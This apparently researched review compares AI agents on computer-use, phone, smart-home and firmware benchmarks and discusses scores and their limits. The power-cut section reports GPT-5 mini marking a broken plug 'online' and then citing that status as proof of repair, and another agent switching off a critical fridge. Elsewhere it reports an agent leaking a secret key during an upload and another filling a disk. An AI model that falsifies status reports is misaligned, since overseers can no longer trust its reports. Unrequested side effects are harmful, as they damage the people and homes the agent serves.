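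### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) is a harder test of computer use than the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, finding the right amounts among messy receipts, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user. Software checks an average of 27 points per task. The strict score counts only tasks with every point correct, while the partial score gives credit for each correct point.

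| System | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | $15.70 |
| Claude Opus 5, two entries | 31.4% and 44.3% | 68.3% and 77.7% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | |

The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 figures are the original ones from June. The Opus 5 entries come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which lists the same model at the same setting twice without explaining the difference. The other two come from the tracking site Steel.dev, which warns that an August release changed both tasks and grading and that Anthropic modified them further for its Fable 5.1 run. Some developers report results only for the 82 tasks that work offline, a subset that *RSIAgent* (2026) describes. The strict score has probably risen by at least half since June and may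 have doubled, but these rows don't give an exact rate.

For a user, the strict score is usually the one that matters, since an accounts department may reject an expense claim with only 20 of 27 details right. Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each task it fully completed, GPT-5.5 about $200 and Simular's agent about $56, by its developer's own figures. Even $56 is far too much for an everyday chore, though these tasks are much longer than most chores.

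Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulation of waiting times on the offline tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and had a partial-credit score of 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Both times are shorter than the human median for the full set of tasks, but someone who has to check and repair the result may not save any time.

In the June failures, agents forgot instructions they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Problems with clicking played little part. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or fixing mistakes. They did worst on tasks that depended on something not currently on the screen.

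These scores also partly measure programming. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to services, and Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and using the screen. Phone apps offer fewer such shortcuts, so a gain on OSWorld 2.0 may not mean an equal gain at using a phone app to control a lamp.

### How far screen work trails coding

METR's 2025 comparison estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. For programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for screen tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

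Inaccurate clicking could explain only part of the lag, because agents did just as badly on WebArena, a web test in which they could read a page's underlying structure instead of an image. The estimates were also rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It took human completion times from recorded demonstrations.

The 2026 scores allow a rough update of the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR assumed that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the tasks in the first OSWorld, or about five successes for every failure. The median task there takes a person about two and a half minutes, including METR's upward adjustment for people who failed. Under METR's assumption, the model's success rate would fall to 50% after 2.7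 doublings of that length, at about 17 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task length is 96 minutes, the same model passed 20.6% of tasks, which gives a horizon of about 20 minutes under the same assumption.

The estimates of 17 and 20 minutes treat every task in a set as if it had the median length, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, they nearly agree, even though one comes from a test score above 50% and the other from a score below it. Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, had a coding horizon of 12 hours, around 40 times as long, so the gap that METR found in 2025 seems to have lasted into mid-2026. METR's figures imply a screen horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. To reach 17 or 20 minutes, it must have doubled about every five months, close to the recent pace in coding.

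Task length predicts difficulty on screens less well than these sums suggest. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Every model in that analysis had a strict score of zero on tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. The researchers also noted that agents often failed at tasks people find easy.

### Phones with real accounts and real pop-ups

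Most phone tests run in a simulator that researchers can reset, without the expired logins and permission requests common on ordinary phones. Alibaba's team therefore built MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 everyday tasks in 104 apps on physical Android phones in China, with live accounts and content. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives these success rates for MobileWorld-Real and AndroidDaily, another test on real phones that is limited to very common tasks.

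| Model | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.4% | 60.9% |

These are high rates for real phones, and several companies' models reach them. MobileWorld-Real also includes many apps that people seldom use, so its results suggest how agents cope with less familiar software. The leading models score 5 to 9 points lower on these apps, while GUI-Owl, another earlier Alibaba model, loses almost half its score. Longer tasks account for some of that drop.

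The test conditions favoured the agents in several ways. The researchers excluded runs that failed because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), an expired login or a network fault from the success rate, though a phone's owner would count these as failures. The agent could hand the phone to a person for steps such as logging in or paying, and then carry on. The team also left out tasks that depended on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because it could not reset them. The test therefore shows that agents can work around pop-ups and find their way through live apps, but it provides little evidence about whether they could pay a bill alone.

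The scores are somewhat uncertain. A script can't inspect the data of apps on a live phone, so five AI judges look at the screenshots and vote. Their verdict matched that of human experts in 92.8% of 666 runs, which means they were wrong about as often as the best agent failed. A lead of three or four points is therefore hard to trust, but judging errors can't explain the gap between 92% and 32%.

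Scoring only the final result also hides mistakes made along the way. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises phone tests for this, because an agent that makes mistakes but reaches the right final screen gets the same score as one that performs every step correctly. Those mistakes hardly matter in a simulator, but on someone's own phone a wrong tap may send a message.

### Actions that cannot be undone

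OSWorld 2.0 checked a subset of its tasks for such side effects. One agent uploaded a project as requested but published a secret access key with it. An ordinary success check would miss the leaked key because the upload worked. Another agent found that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

OpenAI measures this kind of behaviour with an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke it. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. When a separate automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions, the rate fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The comparison with rival models deserves some caution because OpenAI designed and ran the test, and ordinary requests should cause trouble less often than these tasks. For anyone building a phone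 agent, the improvement in Sol is the more useful result, because the reviewer removed about four-fifths of the failures without a change to the model.

Alibaba's agent relies on the user for the same purpose and asks for confirmation before payments, bookings and messages. This makes a serious mistake less likely, but the user has to stay near the phone while the agent works.

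## How reliably can AI control the devices in a home?

An agent that controls a lamp through an API doesn't need to find a button on a screen, but it still has to pick the right lamp out of several, send a command that the lamp accepts, and notice when the requested lamp doesn't exist. Researchers mostly test this in simulated homes, where they can run thousands of requests without mistakes causing real damage.

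### Requests that the home cannot carry out

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions written by GPT-3.5. About 40% of the test instructions ask only for things the home cannot do. For example, a user asks for the air purifier in a storeroom that has none, and the model should return an error code. A model that guesses instead could start a kitchen appliance or unlock a door.

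The model gets a list of the devices, their states and the commands they accept, and has one chance to write every command the instruction needs. A single wrong command fails the whole instruction. These are the success rates of two OpenAI models, with "examples" meaning four worked examples in the prompt:

| Instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, examples | o3-mini, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
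| One device, possible | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, impossible | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Several devices, all possible | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all impossible | 0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, some possible | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

GPT-4o's zero is less serious than it looks, because it comes from the smallest group, with 97 test instructions, and rose to 61.9% with the worked examples. The examples also helped a lot with ordinary commands. Many of the failures without them probably came from a lack of information about what kind of answer the test required. About a third of GPT-4o's failures involved the wrong format, in one case quotation marks around the name of a heating mode.

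Other mistakes would have annoyed any user. GPT-4o refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. When told to lower a volume of 28 by 3, it set the volume to 20.

The mixed instructions, in which only some parts are possible, contain 6.2 commands on average. Li and colleagues also scored the individual commands with a measure called F1. It combines precision P, the share of the model's commands that were correct, with recall R, the share of the required commands that the model produced:

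F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the mixed instructions, o3-mini had an F1 of 85.6% but a success rate of 38.5%. These figures are consistent. If a model gets each command right 85.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all the commands in an average instruction of 6.2 commands right about 38% of the time (0.856^6.2). F1 is not exactly a success rate per command, so the close match is partly luck.

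*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), published in October, reports tests of six models on 250 of these mixed instructions. The best, a Grok 4 model with a prompt that software had tuned on other HomeBench tasks, reached an F1 of 89.9%. Three others scored between 85% and 89%. The 89.9% should be compared with o3-mini's F1 of 85.6%, not its 38.5%, and the 4.3-point difference is within the sampling margin of up to 6.2 points. By the same rough calculation as before, an F1 of 89.9% means a model completely carries out about half of such requests.

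The two researchers chose inexpensive models, so their figures are a poor guide to what the best models could do in 2026. They also ran each model in an agent loop, but only the Grok model did better that way than with a single answer, and by less than two points.

F1 scores make a home assistant look more reliable than it is because they give credit for partly correct requests. *Trail* (2026), a study of home control that does not depend on a cloud service, counts a request as correct only if every command is correct. One wrong command can leave the job half done or change something the user never mentioned.

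### Errors that come back at once, and errors that don't

HomeBench compares a model's answer with an answer key, while SimuHome, the simulated home from the dishwasher example, checks what happens in the home. Seo and colleagues built SimuHome on the Matter standard, so its devices follow Matter's rules. For instance, an air conditioner must be on before it accepts a fan speed. Temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as devices run, and the software can skip ahead to when a scheduled command is due.

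The benchmark has 600 episodes, covering six types of request with 50 possible and 50 impossible versions of each. For a possible request to change something, the agent passes only if it first looks up what is in the room and the home ends up in the right state, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Of the 18 models, GPT-5.1 did best overall, and GPT-4.1 did best among those that answer without extended reasoning. The table compares these two models on four types of possible request and shows the average time per episode.

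| Request | GPT-4.1 | Time | GPT-5.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 84% | 23 s | 86% | 79 s |
| Indirect request, such as "It feels sticky" | 44% | 24 s | 80% | 109 s |
| Command for a set time | 50% | 27 s | 60% | 121 s |
| Coordinating two appliances | 34% | 30 s | 56% | 113 s |

Each row covers 50 episodes, so the gap on explicit commands is a single episode. To gain that one success, a user would wait almost a minute longer per command. When the task was to coordinate two appliances, such as making a washer and a dishwasher finish together, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 28 episodes and GPT-4.1 in 17. That is a real improvement, but GPT-5.1 still failed almost half the time.

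Some of the gain on indirect requests comes from how the test works. GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked the brightness immediately. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, GPT-4.1's score rose from 44% to 62%.

Extended reasoning helped most clearly with impossible schedules. When a user gave contradictory times for a scheduled command, GPT-5.1 caught the contradiction in all 50 episodes, while GPT-4.1 caught it in 6. GPT-5.1 took 13.5 seconds on average, about as long as GPT-4.1. But when the impossible request involved coordinating two appliances, GPT-5.1 handled it properly in only 44% of cases.

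Scheduling is much harder for an agent than switching something on, and Seo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the missing error message described earlier. An agent that sets an air conditioner's fan speed without turning the unit on can correct the mistake if the command is immediate, but a scheduled command fails later and unseen.

Asking GPT-4.1 to check its own plans helped even less here than with the dishwasher, and the model repaired none of its failed attempts to coordinate two appliances. When the researchers had the system notify the agent that its scheduled commands had failed, the agent recovered in 55% to 67% of cases, which is good evidence that the missing error message matters. Seo and colleagues point out that this recovery rate is an upper limit, because a real home would need some way to detect every failure.

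Error messages would not catch every mistake, either. A quarter of GPT-4.1's scheduling errors were mistakes about time. If an agent schedules a lamp for 19:00 instead of 20:00, the lamp turns on as programmed and the platform reports no error. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to compare the result with what the user wanted, and agents did that check badly.

Seo and colleagues trained two smaller models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. Both got better at recognising impossible requests, a task where the agent can follow much the same steps each time, but neither improved at coordinating appliances.

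### More devices, more mistakes

*SMH-Bench*, released in June 2026 by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, covers newer models and a wider range of requests. It has 1,100 tasks and results for 13 models. An agent fails a task that involves changing devices if it also alters one it should have left alone.

The developers tested each model in two ways. With a full description of the home, the model answered once. With tools, it began with little more than a list of rooms and devices and had to look up the rest, as an agent in a real home would. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in both:

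| Task | Full description | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple commands | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Vague requests | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Stored rules | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Follow-up requests | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Remembered preferences | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Questions about the home | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Average | 83.5% | 85.2% |

Tools helped most with vague requests such as "the room is too dark", because the model could check the lamps and curtains before it acted or asked a question.

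Almost every strong model did worst on stored rules, and no model scored above 70.7% on them. A typical task is to write a rule that turns off the foyer light and sets the volume of a living-room screen when nobody has moved in the kitchen for 15 minutes. The rule has to trigger under the right conditions and then take the right actions. In one failed run, a model found the motion sensors it needed for a staircase light, asked the user to confirm a detail and never wrote the rule. GPT-5.4 scored 65.3% with a full description but only 49.3% with tools.

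This gives less reason to think of stored rules as the predictable option. Users can read a rule before saving it, but people who wanted to avoid programming their home may not notice that a condition is missing.

The averages also depend on the size of the home. Half of the tasks take place in small homes with an average of 5.5 devices. The medium homes have 35 on average, and the large one has 135 devices in 31 rooms. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available Chinese model, when it worked with tools:

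| Task | Small homes | Medium homes | Large home |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 85.6% | 68.8% | 57.7% |
| Simple commands | 90.7% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Several devices | 80.8% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| Stored rules | 74.7% | 62.2% | 40.0% |

Simple commands still work fairly well in a bigger home, since "turn on the kitchen fan" still refers to one fan. A request to dim every light above 80% brightness becomes harder. In a home with five devices, the agent may need to check two lamps, while in a large home it has to find all the lamps, check each one and dim only those above 80%.

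Part of the drop comes from the test's limit of ten tool calls. In one run, a model inspected four lamps individually, adjusted one and ran out of calls before it reached the air conditioning or the music. Excessive tool use accounted for 29% of DeepSeek's errors in this setting. But even when DeepSeek had a full description and needed no tools, its score fell from 81.6% to 32.0% on multi-device tasks, so a higher limit would not remove the problem.

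Larger models do better, but their scores also fall as homes get bigger. Qwen3.5-397B, from Alibaba, scored 84.9% in small homes, 79.4% in medium ones and 57.7% in the large home. All the large-home tasks share one floor plan and one set of devices, so the last figure may reflect oddities of that particular home. Very few families own 135 connected devices, but an enthusiast who has replaced the bulbs and switches in every room can easily own 35, so the drop between 5 and 35 devices matters more.

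### Noticing faults, gestures and voices

A home assistant could also watch for problems without being asked. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect them. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal. The rest contain a fault, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time, or a humidifier that stays on while the humidity keeps falling. Some samples show the state of 62 devices at one moment, and others are sequences of events in which the fault only shows over time.

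On the snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1 score for detecting faults, 79.3%, but it raised false alarms on 29.7% of the normal samples. GPT-5 scored almost the same, 79.0%, with false alarms on only 5.5% of the normal samples, but it missed 31% of the faults.

GPT-5's false-alarm rate would be a problem in a real home because faults are rare. If 1% of snapshots showed a fault, GPT-5 would correctly flag about 0.7 of every 100 snapshots and wrongly flag about 5.4. Only about one alarm in nine would be real, so most people would switch the feature off.

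The sequences were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, 67.6%, but it wrongly flagged 78.2% of the normal sequences. Half of the sequences were faulty, so a program that flagged every one would have an F1 of 66.7%, only 0.9 points lower.

Most home benchmarks use written requests, but people point at things and say "turn that off". *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on such requests, using 1,360 synthetic scenes and 272 recorded with actors in real rooms. Each model received images or video, along with sound from several directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, achieving the user's goal in 73.4% of episodes.

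When the user named the device, Gemini scored 81.0% and people scored 82.1%. When the user pointed at the device, Gemini scored 71.5% and people scored 89.4%. The gap was widest for phrases like "the air conditioner in my room", which depend on who is speaking. Gemini scored 57.3% on these and people scored 80.4%.

Jung and colleagues examined the errors of four of the other models. When the speaker pointed, about half of the wrong choices were the device nearest to the speaker's hand or body. When the speaker faced the camera and said "on my right", three of the four models failed more than 70% of the time, because the speaker's right is on the left of the picture. For "my room", the models often never looked up who lived in the home. That mistake looks fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro tools for recognising faces, voices and gestures, with guidance on when to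 use them, its score on such requests rose from 47.7% to 58.3%.

### Agents in a power cut

Managing electricity gives an agent a longer task and more freedom to choose its actions. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) simulated power cuts in a live Home Assistant system with simulated devices. The agents had access to more than 90 tools through MCP. They got four hours' warning of a power cut, one hour's warning or none.

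Before the power cut, the agent should charge the electric car, whose battery then powers the home. During the cut, it has to keep critical devices such as medical equipment running without draining the battery. Afterwards, some devices come back switched off, with wrong settings or not at all, and the agent should return each to its earlier state. The researchers ran nine models, most of them small or cheap, a total of 810 times in the same test home.

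DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed 96% of the faults after the cut, and Qwen3.8-27B fixed 94%. Qwen is small enough to run on a home computer, so it could work without an internet connection. GPT-5 nano fixed the fewest faults, at 20%. Models that fixed more faults did not always make better decisions during the cut. Qwen met 84% of the critical demand for power, while GPT-5 mini, which fixed fewer faults, met 96%.

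The researchers also used software to rewrite the agents' instructions to improve their results. Qwen then kept more charge in the car (28% instead of 20%), but the share of critical demand it met fell to 62%. Five other models also kept more charge but met less critical demand. Someone setting up such a system can easily improve the measure they are tracking while making the home less safe.

The records of individual runs are more worrying than the averages:

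- gpt-oss-120b noted that the car needed charging but did nothing, because it had overlooked the tool for it.
- gpt-oss-20b turned off a fridge that the system had marked as critical.
- GPT-5 nano treated a disaster warning as a software fault and set about filing a bug report.
- GPT-5 mini could not reconnect a plug for a television, so it sent a message that marked the plug as "online", and later used that status as proof that the repair had worked.

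The false status is the worst of these, even though it involved only a television. Other routines in the home rely on the same information, and an agent that does this with a television plug might do it with a medical device or a security camera. It also undermines the remedy that SimuHome's results suggest, because better error messages don't help if the agent can overwrite them.

The same two researchers had included a smaller test of failures in their October paper, with 25 written scenarios such as a cloud outage or two sensors that disagree. No model had an F1 score above 49%. F1 compares the agent's commands with a fixed list, so an agent that solved the problem differently could still lose points. This may explain some of the gap between these scores and Qwen's 94%.

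### Twenty requests a day

Suppose a household makes 20 simple requests a day, or 600 in 30 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeds at 94% of simple commands, would fail at about 36 of them. To fail only once a month, an assistant would need a success rate of about 99.8%.

| Success rate | Failures in 30 days | Days without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 85.2% | 89 | 1 |
| 94% | 36 | 9 |
| 99% | 6 | 25 |
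| 99.8% | 1 | 29 |

The last column assumes that failures are independent. Going from 94% to 99.8% means removing about 35 of every 36 failures.

Current benchmarks could hardly confirm a success rate of 99.8%. A system would have to pass about 1,500 tasks without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least that often. SMH-Bench has only 150 simple commands, and SimuHome has only 50 feasible explicit ones. HomeBench's test set has over 6,000 feasible single-device commands, but Li and colleagues checked only a 10% sample of the machine-written instructions, and a few faulty ones per thousand would be enough to obscure whether a system reaches 99.8%.

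Benchmark tasks also differ from what people ask for at home, because developers choose them to cover many abilities and expose weaknesses. Li and colleagues generated HomeBench's commands from everything the virtual devices could do. Half of SimuHome's episodes are impossible, and simple commands make up only 14% of SMH-Bench. A family probably switches the same few lamps on and off every day and rarely asks for an appliance it doesn't own, so daily use should be easier than the benchmark averages suggest.

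Because households repeat the same requests, failures also cluster. An agent that confuses the two lamps in the hall may do it every evening until someone renames them or learns to phrase the request differently. The household would then have more failure-free days than the table indicates, but one request would almost never work.

Real requests are harder in other ways. People leave out more detail as they get used to an assistant, so they might say "like yesterday, but warmer" without naming a device, room or temperature. *PEC-Home* (2026) found that models made more mistakes as commands got shorter, even when they could consult earlier conversations.

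The failure count also weights all failures equally. If the wrong lamp comes on, the user sees it and tries again, which takes about another 20 seconds with a model as slow as GPT-4.1. But a heating rule with the wrong trigger can fail every night for a week before anyone works out why the bedroom is cold.

### Has home control improved as fast as coding?

These studies can't be used to calculate a doubling time like METR's, because they don't measure how long the tasks take people and scores from different benchmarks can't be combined into a trend. On simple commands, o3-mini scored 84% in HomeBench, GPT-5.1 scored 86% in SimuHome and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% in SMH-Bench. These scores don't necessarily show steady progress, because HomeBench allowed only one answer in homes with at least 47 devices, while half of SMH-Bench takes place in homes with about six devices. *AdaHome* (2026),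 an assistant that uses small models inside the home, completed 86.7% of direct commands, but in a home with 12 devices, so its score doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5.1.

Comparing models within one benchmark is safer, and the results are mixed. On HomeBench's mixed instructions, the gain from 2025 to October 2026 is too small to separate from chance. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 did far better than GPT-4.1 on tasks that needed planning and about the same on explicit commands, though the models differ in more than age, since only GPT-5.1 reasons at length. In OmniSmartHome, the failure rate fell from 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zou and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about six points on snapshots of a home but not on sequences of events.

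None of these results has improved as fast as those on OSWorld, where the best model's failure rate halved about every six months. The comparison is partly unfair because much of the evidence on home control is out of date. HomeBench, SimuHome, SMH-Bench, SmartBench and OmniSmartHome have no published results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the two studies by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez deliberately used cheap models. A newer model would have the most room to improve on stored rules and in large homes.

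## Does skill at writing code make AI better at running devices?

Home control has probably improved more slowly than coding, but coding skill could still help indirectly, because a model can write a program that runs the devices. It could write the routines that a home platform stores, or the software that connects a device the platform doesn't support. It could also check a home's configuration for faults. A strong model could build a translation layer (a simple format with a converter behind it) so that a cheaper model can handle everyday requests.

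### The same models on both jobs

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, scored nine models on both writing code and controlling devices. They used Wactorz, an open-source home automation program, with the device lists of two real Home Assistant installations, a household and an office. Seven of the models were small enough to run on a local computer. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, ran on Anthropic's servers. These are the scores of five of the nine:

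| Model | Device commands | Planning an automation | Writing its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 81.9% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.8% | 88% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.1% | 82% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.1% | 84% | 100% |

Across nine models, scores for device commands and code have a correlation of 0.96. That doesn't show that coding practice helps with devices, since a generally better model would do better at both. The link is weaker among the best models. Haiku 4.5 beat Gemma4 26B by 14 points at code but did slightly worse on device commands. Code was the only kind of work on which both Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, beat Gemma4 26B by more than chance would explain. Sonnet 5 may also have a small real lead over Gemma4 26B on device commands, because it was right in all five cases where only one of the two was right.

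The code test was lenient, as a program passed if it compiled and contained the required functions. Kasnesis and colleagues therefore also tried 46 requests on a live installation, where a person checked that each request did the right thing and changed nothing else. When Sonnet 5 did everything, 40 requests succeeded. When Sonnet 5 only planned automations and wrote code, and local models did the rest, 39 succeeded at 28% of the cost. When local models did everything, 36 succeeded, and the three additional failures all needed a schedule, a rule or a new program. So using the better coding model helped with requests that called for code, but made almost no difference to commands like "turn off the TV".

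### Samsung's simple format for household rules

Routines on SmartThings, Samsung's home platform, are hard for a model to write. The platform stores them as JSON, a text format for structured data, and even a simple rule needs several nested layers and a stated type for every value. *Description-Guided Intermediate Representations* (Jang, 2026) describes a workaround from Samsung in which a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed a simpler format, and a cheaper one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fills it in for each request. Ordinary code, which Opus also wrote, then converts the result into SmartThings JSON.

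Opus started with example requests and the correct routine for each. It described each routine in plain English, keeping the conditions, values and order of actions but leaving out the platform's field names and nesting. It then designed the new format from only the requests and descriptions, so that it couldn't copy the platform's complicated layout. It received the platform's specification only after designing the format, and then wrote the converter. Software tested the converter by turning known routines into the new format and back, then checking whether anything was missing.

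Flash-Lite then tried 70 practice requests. Opus studied the failures, revised the instructions, the examples or the converter, and ran all 70 again. Jang ran the whole process three times. The first drafts scored 44%, 88% and 95% on the final test requests, and the revised versions scored between 97% and 99%.

The final test had 100 requests. The correct response to 22 of them was to refuse, for example because the home lacked the device. For the others, the finished routine had to match the expected one, apart from a few permitted variations.

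| What Flash-Lite wrote | Average accuracy | Range over three builds | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's format, directly | 85% | 82–86% | 6.1 s |
| A simple format based on the platform's own | 95% | 92–99% | 4.6 s |
| A simple format based on descriptions | 98% | 97–99% | 4.7 s |

Opus had also tuned the instructions for direct writing, so the 13-point gap reflects the format and converter, not just better prompting. Ten of those points came from having any simple format. The three from the descriptions are less certain, and with another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the descriptions added less than one point. Descriptions can help in cases like one where a user wanted the air conditioner in dry mode at 17:00 every day and Flash-Lite wrote the mode as "dry". In one build based on the platform's format, the converter required a labelled text value and rejected the plain word.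 In a build based on descriptions, the converter accepted the word and added the label.

Opus was 97% accurate when it filled in formats that it had developed and tested by itself. Flash-Lite, the cheaper model, was 93% accurate with the same formats, but 98% accurate after Opus saw its mistakes and revised the formats. A request costs about 0.7 US cents at regular prices.

Samsung put the system into its SmartThings Pet Care Assistant, launched in September 2026. The assistant plans a set of routines, the user taps "Start care", and the platform's existing routine system runs them from then on. Jang attributes this design to the cost and computing power needed for an agent to watch and control the devices all the time. If the assistant can't turn part of its plan into a routine, it replans once and then leaves out whatever still fails.

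Customers will probably see a lower success rate than 98%. Privacy rules and other constraints kept Samsung from using real requests, so a language model wrote the test cases. The developers had already used both test homes, one with 34 devices and one with 4, while reviewing the system. Similar requests could also appear in both the practice and test sets. The test covered only the writing of routines, not the assistant's planning or whether a routine was useful once it was running.

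### Keeping solutions for next time

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents IoTGPT, which also stores a model's work for reuse, but does so while people use the system. IoTGPT splits a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into parts, such as setting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. For each part, it writes commands with blanks for the values, which it fills in from the user's known preferences. It stores the commands, so a later request to keep the kitchen cool can reuse the air conditioner part. Before running commands in the real home, IoTGPT tests them in a simulated copy and sends any errors back to the model.

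Yu and colleagues compared IoTGPT with two earlier systems, Sasha and SAGE, on 97 requests, using simulated devices on SmartThings. With GPT-4o as the model, Sasha, which handles each request in one piece, completed 49%. IoTGPT completed 84% on a first pass and about 92% on a second pass with its memory filled. The second pass was 34% faster and 25% cheaper than the first. SAGE, which plans every request from scratch, was the slowest and most expensive of the three, taking up to 151 seconds and costing up to $4.20 for a single request. The researchers report that IoTGPT cut waiting time by up to 78% and cost by up to 44% compared with the earlier systems.

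The second pass used reworded versions of the same 97 requests, so the 92% measures how well IoTGPT did on problems it had already handled. This is a fair test of daily use, because families repeat requests, but it says little about how IoTGPT would handle something new. The 92% also can't be compared with Samsung's 98%, because IoTGPT had to interpret vague wishes as well as clear rules, while its scoring ignored personal settings such as the exact temperature.

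### Repairing a home's configuration

Home Assistant users often need help with faults. *SmartHomeSecure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 190 configuration discussions in the Home Assistant user community, and 68% of those discussions were about debugging. In that study, existing tools detected at most 14 of 129 faulty cases and repaired none.

Wang and colleagues built a repair tool and tested it on 100 published Home Assistant files after inserting one fault into each. The tool repaired between 85 and 93 of them, depending on the language model. The faults were easy, though, because all were errors of form, such as wrong indentation or a missing colon, and ordinary rule-based software had located each one before the model tried to repair it. The researchers compared the repaired files with the originals but never ran them. The test did not cover rules that are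 correctly written but use the wrong motion sensor, the kind of mistake an owner would find hardest to spot.

Some faults only appear when two rules interact, for instance if one opens a window to let in air and another closes it to save heat. *SHACR* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to look for such conflicts before the rules take effect and leaves the decision to the user. Its developers warn that incomplete or misleading rule descriptions can cause errors in the analysis.

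A coding agent can also work on a whole smart home system. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Android Authority writer Bhutani (2026) describes giving Claude access to a Home Assistant system full of leftover devices and broken automations. Claude correctly summarised the bedroom, down to lights at 52% brightness, and then searched the device list for dead entries and inconsistent names. Bhutani found the results much better than expected, though they took some workarounds. The setup involved the command line, an access token and a configuration file, and it let Claude switch devices as well as read their status. One enthusiast's experience doesn't show how often such an audit succeeds. Simpler setups are appearing, such as the Homey update that Wilmot (2026) reported in *Homey's latest update lets ChatGPT build your smart home for you*.

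### Writing the software inside a device

Connecting an unsupported device may require a driver, which is software that lets a computer control hardware, or new firmware, which is the program that runs on the device's own chip. Firmware is a good test of whether skill at writing code carries over to running devices, because it is code that has to work in the physical world.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware tasks using simulated chips, sensors, buttons and displays. When the models had only a compiler to check their work, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but a fifth of those failed when run. Letting the models run the program and read its printed output raised the overall pass rate by less than a percentage point, to 80.8%. When they could also change the sensor readings, press the buttons and inspect the hardware, the pass rate rose to 89.1%.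 The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2%.

One task shows why printed output helped so little. The program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but it set the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, so the agent saw nothing wrong. It found the mistake only when it could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and see that the reading stayed at zero.

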